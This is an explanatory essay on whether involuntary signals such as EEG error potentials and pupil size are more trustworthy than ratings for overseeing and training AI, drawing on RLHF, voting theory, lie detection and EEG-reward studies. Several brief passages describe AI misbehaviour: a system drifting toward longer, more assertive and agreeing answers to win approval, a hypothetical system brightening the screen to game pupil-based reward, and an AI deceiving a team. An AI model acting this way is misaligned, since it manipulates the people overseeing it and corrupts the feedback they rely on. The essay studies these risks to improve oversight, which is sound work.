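# Are involuntary human signals more trustworthy for overseeing AI, or only harder to correct?

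## The signals people give and how much control they have over them

An oversight signal is anything that developers take from a person and use to judge, train or stop an AI system. Most signals today are deliberate judgments, in which someone reads an output and rates it, compares it with another, comments on it or gives an order. A smaller body of research uses involuntary signals, which are responses that a person cannot easily produce or suppress at will, such as a widening pupil or the change in brain activity that follows a noticed error. These signals take little extra effort to give. They are also hard to fake, which raises the hope that they are more trustworthy than ratings.

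For example, a reviewer checking an AI model's answers might wear an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records electrical activity at the scalp. She might click "approve" at about the same moment that the cap records the response that usually follows an error a person has noticed. Because the two signals conflict, the system's designers have to decide which one the system should rely on as evidence about the answer and which it should follow as an instruction about what to do next.

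This record has several possible explanations, and the two signals alone don't show which is correct. She may have spotted a mistake and clicked out of habit. She may have stumbled over an odd word, thought again and found it correct, in which case the click is the better-informed signal. She may have seen the mistake and approved anyway because her employer wants the queue cleared. Or the decoder, the statistical model that turns a raw recording into a claim about what she thinks or feels, may have been wrong.

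*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory version of this case. The study showed 27 people an image for six seconds, then a sentence about it written by an AI model, one word every 750 milliseconds. Half the sentences contained a hallucination, a plausible but false detail. Participants pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the image, and were right 84% of the time. False words that they caught drew stronger early brain responses than either correct words or false words that they missed. Hallucinations were also harder to predict from the EEG when participants had missed them. The brain response and the key press therefore seem often to miss the same errors, and a recording adds most when the two differ, as with the reviewer above.

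### How a click becomes training

A person's approval of one answer can affect later ones, because developers use people's choices to train systems, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a loop in which developers collect people's comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the system to raise the score, called the reward, that the model gives.

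The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a hidden score $r$. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. To fit the scores, the developer starts with the comparisons. If people pick A in 73 out of 100, the developer looks for the scores that make this result most likely, and the gap between them is close to 1.

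Random slips shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B, but errors that all favor the same answer can reverse it. If one click in ten lands on the wrong button by mistake, A's share falls from 73% to about 68% and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.77, but A still scores higher. If instead B is the longer answer and one rater in three always picks the longer answer without reading, A's share drops to about 49% and the reward model scores B higher.

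Real feedback is biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Training then uses the reward model's score as a proxy for what people want, so a system that scores higher for confidence will write more confidently. The formula also uses only which answer the labeller chose, not why, so it treats a careful choice and an absent-minded one alike.

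Proposals to train on brain signals keep the same training loop but change its input. Harada and Oseki (2025) inferred preferences from the EEG of annotators who were only reading. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a reward model that predicts neural signals alongside explicit ratings.

### From written reasons to brain responses

According to the psychologist Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, a person controls a process when she has a goal about it, the result she wants comes about, and the goal causes that result. The goal can be to start the process or to prevent, change or stop it, and she may be able to do one but not the other. She may also reach a goal only partly, so control comes in degrees. Awareness is separate from control. For any channel, then, we can ask whether she can produce the signal, whether she can hold it back, and whether she notices it.

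Reviewers have the most control over their written reasons. A reviewer chooses each word, leaves out whatever she wants and can reread before sending, though she may still lack insight into her own preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI responses with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings, but the priorities people stated over broad attributes, such as factuality and safety, did not predict that weight. People had equal control over both kinds of statement.

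She has nearly as much control over a rating, but it lets her express far less. A score of 40 out of 100 can mean that the answer was wrong, rude, or three paragraphs too long.

The next signals, habitual clicks and reading time, are behavioural. A person does something for another purpose, and a developer then treats it as feedback, often by inferring a preference from it. The reviewer's "approve" may belong here too, despite its label. After approving forty answers in a row, she may click before she has decided anything about the forty-first. She has control in the sense that she could have stopped the click, but she didn't start it in order to endorse that answer. Similarly, she can slow her reading on purpose if she knows that someone is timing her, but otherwise she gives her reading time no thought.

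People have only partial control over their facial expressions. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* counts the eyebrow flash and the look of contempt among the expressions people control. Holding an expression back can be harder. The same article cites a mock crime interrogation in which liars could not keep their eyebrows and lip corners completely still, even when told to. However, *Expression Authenticity* notes that research has found no strong support for the idea that particular facial muscles reliably indicate genuine feeling.

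*Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) describes pupil responses as partly reflexive and partly voluntary. Light always makes the pupil constrict, but a light at the edge of vision has a stronger effect when a person chooses to attend to it. Training can extend this influence unevenly. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation* (Imhof, Raschle and colleagues, 2026), 23 people received three sessions of live feedback on their own pupil size. By the third session they had become better at shrinking their pupils through mental strategies, but not measurably better at enlarging them. People have about the same level of control over skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become active. Few people could say how either measure was changing at a given moment.

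People have the least direct control over their brain responses. The best-studied candidate for oversight is the error-related potential, a pattern in the EEG that appears within a fraction of a second of a mistake. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on it. People produce it without training or instruction, including when they watch another person or a machine make a mistake. In an early study with five people, a decoder distinguished error responses from correct ones with about 80% accuracy. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) recommends these potentials as a reward for training because they are "automatically and involuntarily generated".

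Even so, the reviewer has some influence over her response. It varies with attention and engagement, so she weakens the signal if she lets her mind wander, even though she isn't faking anything. Chavarriaga and colleagues also report that the response tends to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they operate it, and the reviewer is monitoring.

A person can notice an error without noticing her own response to it. The brain's response to one's own mistakes also has separable parts. An early wave peaks around 50 milliseconds after the mistake, and a later one, the error positivity, between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Researchers link the later wave to awareness of the error. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, found that people could report their errors, and showed the later wave, when the early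 one was missing. People also adjust their behaviour after errors they don't know they made, according to *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*. A designer who wants to know whether the reviewer noticed something therefore has to say which part of the response the decoder reads.

Ranking signals by control differs from the more common division into explicit and implicit feedback. The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classes a button press as explicit, because a system can use it directly, and gestures, natural language and physiological signals as implicit, because they need interpreting. The reviewer's spoken remark therefore falls in the same group as her brain waves, although she controls the remark almost completely. The survey partly addresses this with a separate dimension, intent,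 which lists facial expressions, gaze and brain error potentials as feedback that people can give unintentionally.

### Who can distort the feedback

Strategic distortion means giving a signal that differs from what one thinks in order to change what the system does. It need not be malicious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling many people's comparisons into one Bradley–Terry score can create incentives to report strategically when their preferences differ. Suppose the reviewer likes short answers and knows that most of her colleagues like long ones. She can shift the shared score toward short answers by rejecting every long one, including those she thought were good. Involuntary signals are most promising against this kind of distortion, because she cannot easily produce a brain response that matches a false rejection.

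The AI system under review can also distort feedback unintentionally. Chen and colleagues bring together earlier findings that models built to mimic human raters favour longer responses, that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and that people prefer responses that agree with them. A system rewarded for approval during training will drift toward responses that are longer, more assertive and more likely to agree with the reviewer. The reviewer still clicks honestly, but her judgement was distorted while she was reading.

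Whoever builds or reads the decoder also has some control over the feedback. With a button press, they do little beyond choosing the question and the buttons. Metz and colleagues write the step from measurement to feedback as a function that leaves an explicit signal unchanged, whereas an implicit signal has to pass through a statistical model that somebody has trained on labelled examples. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) shows where the labels can come from. The researchers recorded blood flow at the front of the brain in 25 people who watched or steered software agents in three tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. When people were only watching, the researchers made the agent start failing partway through some attempts and labelled everything after that point as poor. Their decoders separated good from poor behaviour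 with an average F1 score of 67%, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught.

Those labels did not reflect the participants' own opinions of the agent. If a viewer found a landing outside the flags acceptable, the researchers would still have labeled her blood flow as a response to failure. A decoder trained this way learns to detect how the brain responds when an agent departs from the researchers' standard, which may differ from how it responds when the person disapproves. A forum post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, makes the related point that someone has to "ground" the signals in actual sentiments. It leaves open whether the result would be much better than asking people to rate on a finer scale.

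### What "trustworthy" can mean

A "trustworthy" signal can mean one that is hard to fake, accurate, hard for the AI system to exploit, or authoritative, meaning entitled to direct what the system does. An argument for one of these properties is easy to mistake for an argument for all four.

Pupil size shows that a signal can be hard to fake but still inaccurate or easy to exploit. Few people can widen their pupils on command, so the measure is fairly hard to fake. It is less accurate, because pupils widen with arousal and mental effort from any source. A wide pupil halfway through an answer might mean that the reviewer caught an error, that the sentence was hard to follow, or that the room had got darker. The measure could also be very easy to exploit. Suppose developers took small pupils as a sign that the reviewer was calm and satisfied, and rewarded a system for them. If the system could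 adjust the display, it could raise its score by making the screen brighter, and the reviewer could do very little to stop her pupils from shrinking.

Anyone can fake a written verdict, but a sincere one from an expert who has had time to think may be the most accurate signal available.

A signal's accuracy also depends on what it is used to judge, which could be the answer, the reviewer's first reaction to it, or her opinion after a second look. The 67% that Santaniello and colleagues report is a measure of how well brain data predicted the agent's performance. The same data might predict the viewer's opinion better or worse. In the running case, the EEG could accurately record a moment's surprise and still be wrong about both the answer and the reviewer's considered view of it.

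A signal's authority comes from the person's right to give the order, not from the signal's accuracy. If the reviewer in charge presses a stop button by mistake, the system should still stop, because she is entitled to give that order. This standing is the signal's legitimacy, which is separate from its value as evidence. A perfect decoder would establish what happened in her brain, but it would take a further argument to show that this outranks what she clicked. A system can therefore treat the decoded signal as evidence and still obey the click, by letting her approval stand and showing her the answer again with the suspect sentence marked.

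## Whether a person can fake or suppress an involuntary signal

### What makes a signal hard to fake

Biologists have studied honest signals closely because an animal watching a rival's display usually has no other way to check it. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper sort signals by what keeps them reliable. One kind, the index, has a direct physical link to the thing it shows. For example, a tiger shows its size by scratching a tree as high as it can reach, and a smaller tiger can't leave a mark that high. In a letter reproduced in Hasson's *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, Maynard Smith explains that he chose the word "index" because in semiotics it means "signifying in virtue of a causal relation between sign and object", and because he wanted a term that suggested being hard to fake.

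*Honest Signaling* (Hurd) traces the idea of costly signals to Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in the mid-1970s that a wasteful display is honest because only the most able animals can sustain it. A conventional signal, such as a word or a badge, has meaning only because senders and receivers treat it that way. Anyone can produce one, so it stays honest only while senders have no reason to lie or suffer for lying. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) reports that two standard overviews don't count a signal as costly when punishment of liars keeps it honest, partly on the grounds that a costly signal must also burden honest senders. Fraser argues that it should count. Developers can use this kind of punishment by auditing ratings and dropping raters who cheat, which penalizes false ratings without burdening honest raters.

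A score of 9 out of 10 is a conventional signal, which a reviewer can give without reading the answer. A written criticism of a wrong date in the third sentence is closer to a costly signal, because the reviewer has to read the answer to find the error. A widened pupil is an index of arousal and effort, but not of disapproval. A reviewer who can change her level of arousal can therefore change her pupil size without changing her opinion.

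In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank applies similar reasoning to emotions that make people act against their own interest, such as anger that leads someone to spend more on revenge than the original injury cost. He argues that people have these emotions because they make commitments believable. Thieves avoid a person who will retaliate even at a loss, and business partners look for a person who would feel too guilty to cheat. This works only if other people can tell who has the emotion, so its outward sign has to be hard to produce without feeling it. Frank still expects some imitators to succeed, because checking people closely takes effort and few bother when cheats are rare.

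Frank's argument gives some reason to believe that a reviewer who looks surprised really is surprised. But it relies partly on facial muscles that few people can move at will, and the evidence that particular muscles reveal sincerity is weak. The incentives also differ, because Frank's angry person benefits when others can see her anger and so has no motive to hide it, while a reviewer in an EEG cap may have strong reasons to hide what she feels, for instance if her employer wants the answers approved.

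### When exaggeration pays

Raters distort their feedback for various reasons. Someone paid per item may click without reading, and someone who fears a manager may approve an answer she dislikes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) addresses raters who misreport to steer the trained system, for example to reinforce a narrative they favour. How much these raters can gain depends on how the developer combines the ratings.

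Suppose three raters say how detailed a system's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they honestly want 4, 5 and 6. If the system adopts the mean, honest scores give 5. The third rater can report 9 instead, and the mean becomes

$$\frac{4+5+9}{3} = 6$$

which is exactly what she wants. The first rater can do the same in the other direction. If he reports 0, the mean falls to about 4.7, and if she then goes up to 10, it returns to 5. The outcome is back where it started, but the data now contain two extreme opinions that nobody holds.

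The median, the middle score, is also 5 when everyone is honest. If the third rater reports 9, the median is still 5. She can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves the result further from the 6 she wants. The other two can't gain from a false score either, and this holds whatever scores their colleagues give.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting rules cannot generally stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Their result covers rules that turn everyone's ranking of the options into a single winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

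The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the example because the raters' rankings are restricted to single-peaked ones. This means that the options lie on a line and each rater likes an option less the further it is, in either direction, from her one favourite point. Without this restriction, a rater can gain by lying. For example, the third rater might want either very full answers or very short ones, so that 10 is her favourite and 5 is the worst. If she honestly reports 10, the median is 5, but if she falsely reports 0, the median is 4, which she prefers.

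Ordinary preference training is harder than choosing a point on a line, because answers differ in many ways at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a mathematical model of this case, in which each labeller values an answer by a weighted sum of its features and the developer wants the system that gives the labellers the highest average satisfaction. They show that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a labeller who strongly disagrees with the rest overstates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

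They then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a method that never rewards misreporting must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two outputs. With $k$ labellers, such a method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten labellers. This is the worst case over all possible sets of preferences, and labellers who mostly agree would lose much less.

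Their remedy leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because these estimates are uncertain, the developer then picks the system that does best on a pessimistic reading of them. The bound on what a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons she supplies, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. With enough labellers and comparisons, the chosen system approaches the best one. The proof assumes that the system can vary every feature independently, but the features of real answers are often linked. For example, an answer that cites more sources is usually longer.

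A developer can sometimes remove the motive to fake and still collect deliberate judgments. This helps only with people who care about the combined result, not with raters who click without reading or whose manager is watching.

Involuntary signals would avoid the theorem in another way. The theorem applies to people who choose what to report, and a person who can't choose her brain response can't falsify it. This advantage depends entirely on her lack of control, and several lines of research have tested how much control people have.

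### Choices that show in the pupil

There is good evidence that the pupil can reveal a choice before a person announces it. In *Pupil dilation betrays the timing of decisions*, Einhäuser, Koch and Carter (2010) showed people five digits one after another and asked them to select one and keep it secret until the end of the trial. Pupil dilation alone predicted their selection, whether they chose for themselves, with or without a reward, or followed a cue telling them which digit to take. The dilation seemed to reflect a decision settling after it was made, rather than the weighing beforehand. It therefore shows that someone has picked an option, but not whether she likes it.

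In *How to Become a Mentalist*, Naber, Stoll and colleagues (2013) tested how reliably pupil dilation reveals a player's choice in rock-paper-scissors. They filmed the left eye of three people playing against a computer, which read out the three options in random order, four seconds apart. In 45 of 75 games (60%, compared with 33% expected by chance), the pupil was widest after the option the player had chosen. Ten other people then played against the films. They did no better than chance until the researchers told them what to look for. Seven of the ten then won significantly more often than chance.

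Three filmed players is very few, and they pressed a button as they chose. *Decision Making and Oddball Effects on Pupil Size* cites earlier findings that pupils widen more for a tone that calls for a key press than for one that doesn't, so some of the 60% may come from the button press. *Pupil dilation but not microsaccade rate robustly reveals decision formation* (Strauch, Greiter and Huckauf, 2018) reduces this concern. In its letter-selection task, pupil size predicted people's choices despite changes in brightness. The difference in pupil size between target letters and the others was also larger when people responded to a target by not pressing a key.

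These experiments tested only keeping quiet about a choice, though, which is easier than hiding it from a camera. Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, tested whether people can control their pupils. They randomly assigned 56 people to two groups, which practised enlarging and shrinking their pupils for 15 seconds at a time on three days. One group saw a circle that followed their own pupil size, and the other saw a circle that followed somebody else's. Both groups had some success at enlarging their pupils, but the group with real feedback did better overall, got steadily better at shrinking them, and kept its skill in a last session without feedback. A separate group of 25 people could already shift their pupils a little before any training, with only instructions about mental strategies.

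These findings are compatible with the ones about concealed choices. A trained person can keep her pupils somewhat wider or narrower for several seconds. To hide her choice from the camera in the digit experiment, she would have to produce a brief dilation at the wrong digit or cancel the one at the right digit. That requires much finer control, which Meissner and colleagues did not test. A system that scores a reviewer's average pupil size over a whole answer is probably easier to fool than one that measures the response to a particular word.

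Trying to control a signal may also be detectable. Imhof and colleagues played sounds to people trained to control their pupil size. The participants' pupils reacted more strongly to the sounds while they were enlarging or shrinking their pupils than while they were not, which the researchers suggest may reflect the effort involved. If so, a decoder might detect that a reviewer was trying to control her pupils, but it still couldn't recover the response she would have had otherwise.

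### People who try to beat a lie detector

Lie detection is the best-studied case of people with strong reasons to defeat a physiological measurement. The polygraph records responses such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports a median accuracy index of 0.86 across its data sets, with half of the values between 0.81 and 0.91. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the chart than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

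A person can alter every polygraph measurement by conscious effort, and the National Research Council found enough research to worry that people can learn to do so successfully. The evidence didn't settle whether an examiner would notice. The Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident perform well above chance but well below perfection on examinees who aren't trained to defeat them. It also judged that the available studies overestimate accuracy in real use.

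The Council worried most about people who pose serious security threats, because they have the motive and the resources to prepare. For any signal recommended as hard to fake, accuracy measured on volunteers with nothing at stake is likewise weak evidence of how well it would work on the few people who would gain most from faking it. Most raters of AI answers probably have no reason to train themselves to fool a decoder, but a contractor whose income depends on the result might.

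The polygraph can also change what people say without measuring anything. Examinees do make admissions, but the Council found no evidence that they do so more readily with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. An EEG cap could affect reviewers similarly. If they think it will expose a false click, they may click more honestly even if the decoder is poor. The improvement would then come from their deliberate judgments, and it might disappear once they learned how weak the decoder was.

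People can also interfere with brain measurements. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, to look for signs that participants recognised information they were concealing. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex identified deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33% when participants used countermeasures the researchers had taught them, and the clear difference between honest and deceptive responses across the group disappeared. Nobody can redirect blood in the prefrontal cortex simply by deciding to, but the participants' indirect control was enough to reduce the test's accuracy.

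Some EEG tests have held up better. They look for the P300, a brain wave that appears about a third of a second after someone recognises a meaningful item. *The effect of mental countermeasures* reports that an older version of the test was vulnerable to deliberate interference, whereas a redesigned version resisted several kinds. Because people no longer have to do two tasks at once in the redesigned test, their response to the concealed item is larger. In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) argue that showing items slowly gives people time to interfere, so they show them fast enough to stay at the fringe of awareness.

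These lie-detection experiments did not measure error-related potentials, but they give some idea of how well people could fake or suppress them. The early wave comes too soon after a mistake for a person to react to it, though she can still weaken it by paying less attention. Producing an error response to an answer she thinks is correct looks much harder. If so, a reviewer could more easily let a bad answer through deliberately than get a good one rejected.

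### Timed tests and clicks that people know about

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people can fake the Implicit Association Test. People taking the test sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, and psychologists use the reaction times to estimate how strongly each person associates two ideas, such as "me" and "outgoing". The key presses are deliberate, but the time pressure makes it hard to control the result. Researchers hoped this would make the test harder to fake than a questionnaire.

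The implicit association test, which is timed, largely resists faking. Steffens, in *Is the implicit association test immune to faking?*, found it much less susceptible than questionnaires on conscientiousness and extraversion, though people with limited experience of the test could fake it too. Cvencek (2010) lists four earlier studies in which people tried to fake the test without instructions and failed, and three in which they had moderate success. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures* reports that faking seems almost impossible on a first attempt but gets easier with practice, and easier still when someone supplies an effective strategy. A professional rater who judges hundreds of answers a week in front of the same sensors has plenty of time to learn what affects them, especially if she can see the result in the system's behaviour.

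Developers can't count on removing faked responses afterwards. In *Lying on the Dissection Table*, Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022) trained classifiers to tell faked responses from honest ones, using seven data sets from 1,039 people that covered both questionnaires and timed tests. The classifiers' success ranged from chance to 100%, depending on the conditions, and they were better at spotting people who faked low scores than people who faked high ones. The researchers could label the faked responses because the studies had set up the faking, but a developer with ordinary rating data has no such labels.

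People need hardly any practice to change their behavioural signals, only an idea of what the system tracks. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and analysed data from 657 of the 750 people they recruited. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing about it. The player chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour between the groups came from what people believed.

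People who thought likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. Nobody had told them that the researchers were counting those clicks, which makes it less likely that they were just doing what they thought was expected of them.

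Listening time was less responsive to the instructions. People who believed the algorithm tracked it did not listen for longer or shorter on average. Their listening times varied somewhat more from song to song, as they would if they were exaggerating their preferences, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who were promised recommendations did listen for less time, apparently because they moved through songs quickly to give more feedback.

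Changing one's behaviour to influence a platform usually isn't dishonest. A listener who presses "like" more often because she has learned that it counts is making her taste clearer. But nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they enjoy so that the platform won't show them too much of it. Someone who skips a favourite song for this reason misrepresents how much she likes it but accurately signals what she wants to hear next, so a developer would misunderstand her by treating the skip as a reaction to the song rather than as an instruction.

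For the user, the skip has become a convention, which she uses because of how she expects the platform to interpret it. Keeping the tracking secret would not fully prevent this. Participants who heard nothing about the algorithm still gave about three more likes and dislikes than those who heard that it tracked listening time, which suggests that they already had their own theory of what a music service tracks.

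## How involuntary signals are decoded and what they measure

A developer has to work out what a brain response means before using it to judge an AI model's answer, even if nobody can fake the response. Decoders learn from labelled recordings, so what they measure depends on the labels as much as on the brain.

### Why some researchers want brain signals

A reviewer may read an answer for a minute and then give a single rating for all of it, so a reward model needs many ratings to learn which kinds of sentence please or annoy people. EEG takes hundreds of measurements per second while the reviewer reads. If a decoder could turn these into a running score, the developer would see where in the answer the reviewer's reaction changed, and the reviewer would only have to read. Proponents accept that this score would be noisy, but some hope that a model trained on it would communicate better even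 with users who wear no sensors.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies suggests more generally that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and that neural data could recover some of the rest. Donoso writes $B(t)$ for a person's brain activity over time and $A(t)$ for their observable actions, including ratings. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, $A(t)$ is a projection of $B(t)$, meaning that it keeps only some of the information. A brain recording, $B^*(t)$, is also incomplete, but it may contain information missing from $A(t)$.

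A brain almost certainly contains more information than a rating does, but the extra information may not be about the answer being rated. Much of the reviewer's brain activity while she reads has to do with moving her eyes, staying upright or thinking about something else. Some of what her rating leaves out is a first reaction that she considered and rejected. The useful test is whether adding a brain recording to the ratings and the text improves predictions of something the developer cares about.

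Poli, Cinel and colleagues (2025) argue that when an AI system deceives a team in a high-stakes task, confidence decoded from the members' EEG remains reliable even after their reaction times and stated confidence stop being reliable. This would be valuable for oversight, because a person who has been fooled will sincerely report being confident.

### From an error response to a reward

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Suzie Kim, Hye-Bin Shin and Seong-Whan Lee used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

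The recordings came from an existing dataset in which 12 people each wore 32 electrodes and watched a robot that sometimes did something unexpected. Preprocessing kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 Hz, reduced the data from 1,000 to 256 measurements per second, and cut out a two-second window for each robot action. Each window therefore contains 512 measurements from each of the 32 electrodes, or 16,384 numbers, most of which reflect brain activity unrelated to the robot.

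Each window was labeled "error" or "no error" according to whether the robot had made an error in that trial. The researchers trained a small neural network called EEGNet to estimate the probability $p$ that a window came from an error trial. Training reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which for an error window is $-\ln p$. The penalty is about 0.11 if the network gives an error window a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The researchers tested the network on each person after training it on the other eleven. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some.

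They then converted the probability into a reward of $1-p$. If the decoder gave an action a 20% probability of looking like an error, the action earned 0.8. The robot's total reward combined this number with the simulator's rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

The study compared the robot's success rate in the last third of training under three kinds of reward. With a sparse reward, which consisted only of the simulator's reward for success and penalty for collisions, the robot almost never learned the task, and its success rate was 0%. With the EEG reward added, it was 39%. With a dense reward, for which the researchers also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path, it was 54%. Success varied greatly between runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis that reports the same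 experiment and results table, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Nobody watched the simulated arm, however. The researchers replayed EEG recorded years earlier, when the 12 people watched a different robot. For the reward to depend on what the arm did, the experiment needed a rule for choosing which recording followed each simulated action, and neither the paper nor the thesis describes one. If the recordings simply played in order, the reward didn't depend on the arm's behaviour. If the simulator chose an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the mistakes had already been identified without the EEG. In that case, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded EEG, but not that people watching the arm would have produced that signal.

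### How much weight to give the decoder

The developer also has to decide how much the decoded signal should count. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested this with the same recordings and a similar task. They used the total reward

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the simulator's sparse reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on the brain signal. When the decoder has no idea, $p$ is 0.5 and the brain signal adds nothing. A likely error lowers the reward and an unlikely one raises it.

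| Weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No EEG | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Results varied so much between runs that the small differences probably mean little. At the highest weight, though, the arm succeeded less often than it did without EEG, and it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues think a high weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious.

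Suppose, for example, that finishing the task earns 5 points and the only route to the goal takes 50 steps, with the decoder reporting an 80% chance of an error at each step. With a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points per step and 4.5 points for the whole route, so finishing is still worthwhile. With a weight of 0.5, the total penalty is 7.5 points, and the arm does better by staying still, as long as staying still carries no penalty. If the decoder was wrong about that route, the arm has learned to avoid the correct one.

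The earlier study tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found the opposite pattern, with 0.7 working best. One difference is that its brain reward was $1-p$, the centred version plus a constant 0.5 at every step. A constant bonus makes no difference if every attempt lasts equally long, but if attempts end when the robot succeeds, it rewards the robot for taking longer. The second study also trained for longer, and its robot could sometimes succeed without any EEG. A weight that works well in one setting may therefore perform badly elsewhere.

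Both teams found their best weight by measuring how often the arm reached a goal they had defined. Developers who use brain signals because they can't easily define a good answer would have no such measure, so they would need some other trusted judgment to set the weight.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the training at a weight of 0.3 with each of the 12 people's decoders, five times per person. The arm learned faster than it did without EEG in nearly every case, including for people whose responses were fairly hard to decode. This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on a few people with unusually clear brain signals. However, all 12 took part in the same original experiment. The second paper describes streaming the recordings one after another, but it also doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to the arm's actions.

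### What brain data adds to a rating or a text

Other researchers have recorded people while they judged the material, which avoids the replay problem. They soon found that decoders don't transfer easily between people. In the blood-flow study by Santaniello and colleagues, a decoder trained and tested on the same person reached an F1 score of 79% at telling good from poor performance by a software agent. Decoders trained on a group scored between 44% and 54% on people outside that group, where guessing would give 50%. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised this to between 52% and 57%.

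Blood flow also lags behind the events that cause it by five to seven seconds, so a system that uses it could probably detect that the last few sentences went badly, but not which word did. Participants described watching some of the agents as "boring", which may have weakened the signal further. The team did not train an agent with these decoders.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used EEG to steer image generators while people looked at the images. Ten people each saw 130 images with the prompts that had produced them, and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". The best decoder matched these presses about 81% of the time, using brain activity that ended 0.3 seconds before the press. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press, which suggests that the decoder wasn't just detecting the hand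 getting ready to move.

The researchers then used the decoder in a loop that generates an image and reads the user's EEG. If the decoder estimates at least a 50% probability that the user is satisfied, the loop stops. Otherwise, a second AI model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the loop repeats. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% at the end of the loop. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, it rose from 3% to 28%.

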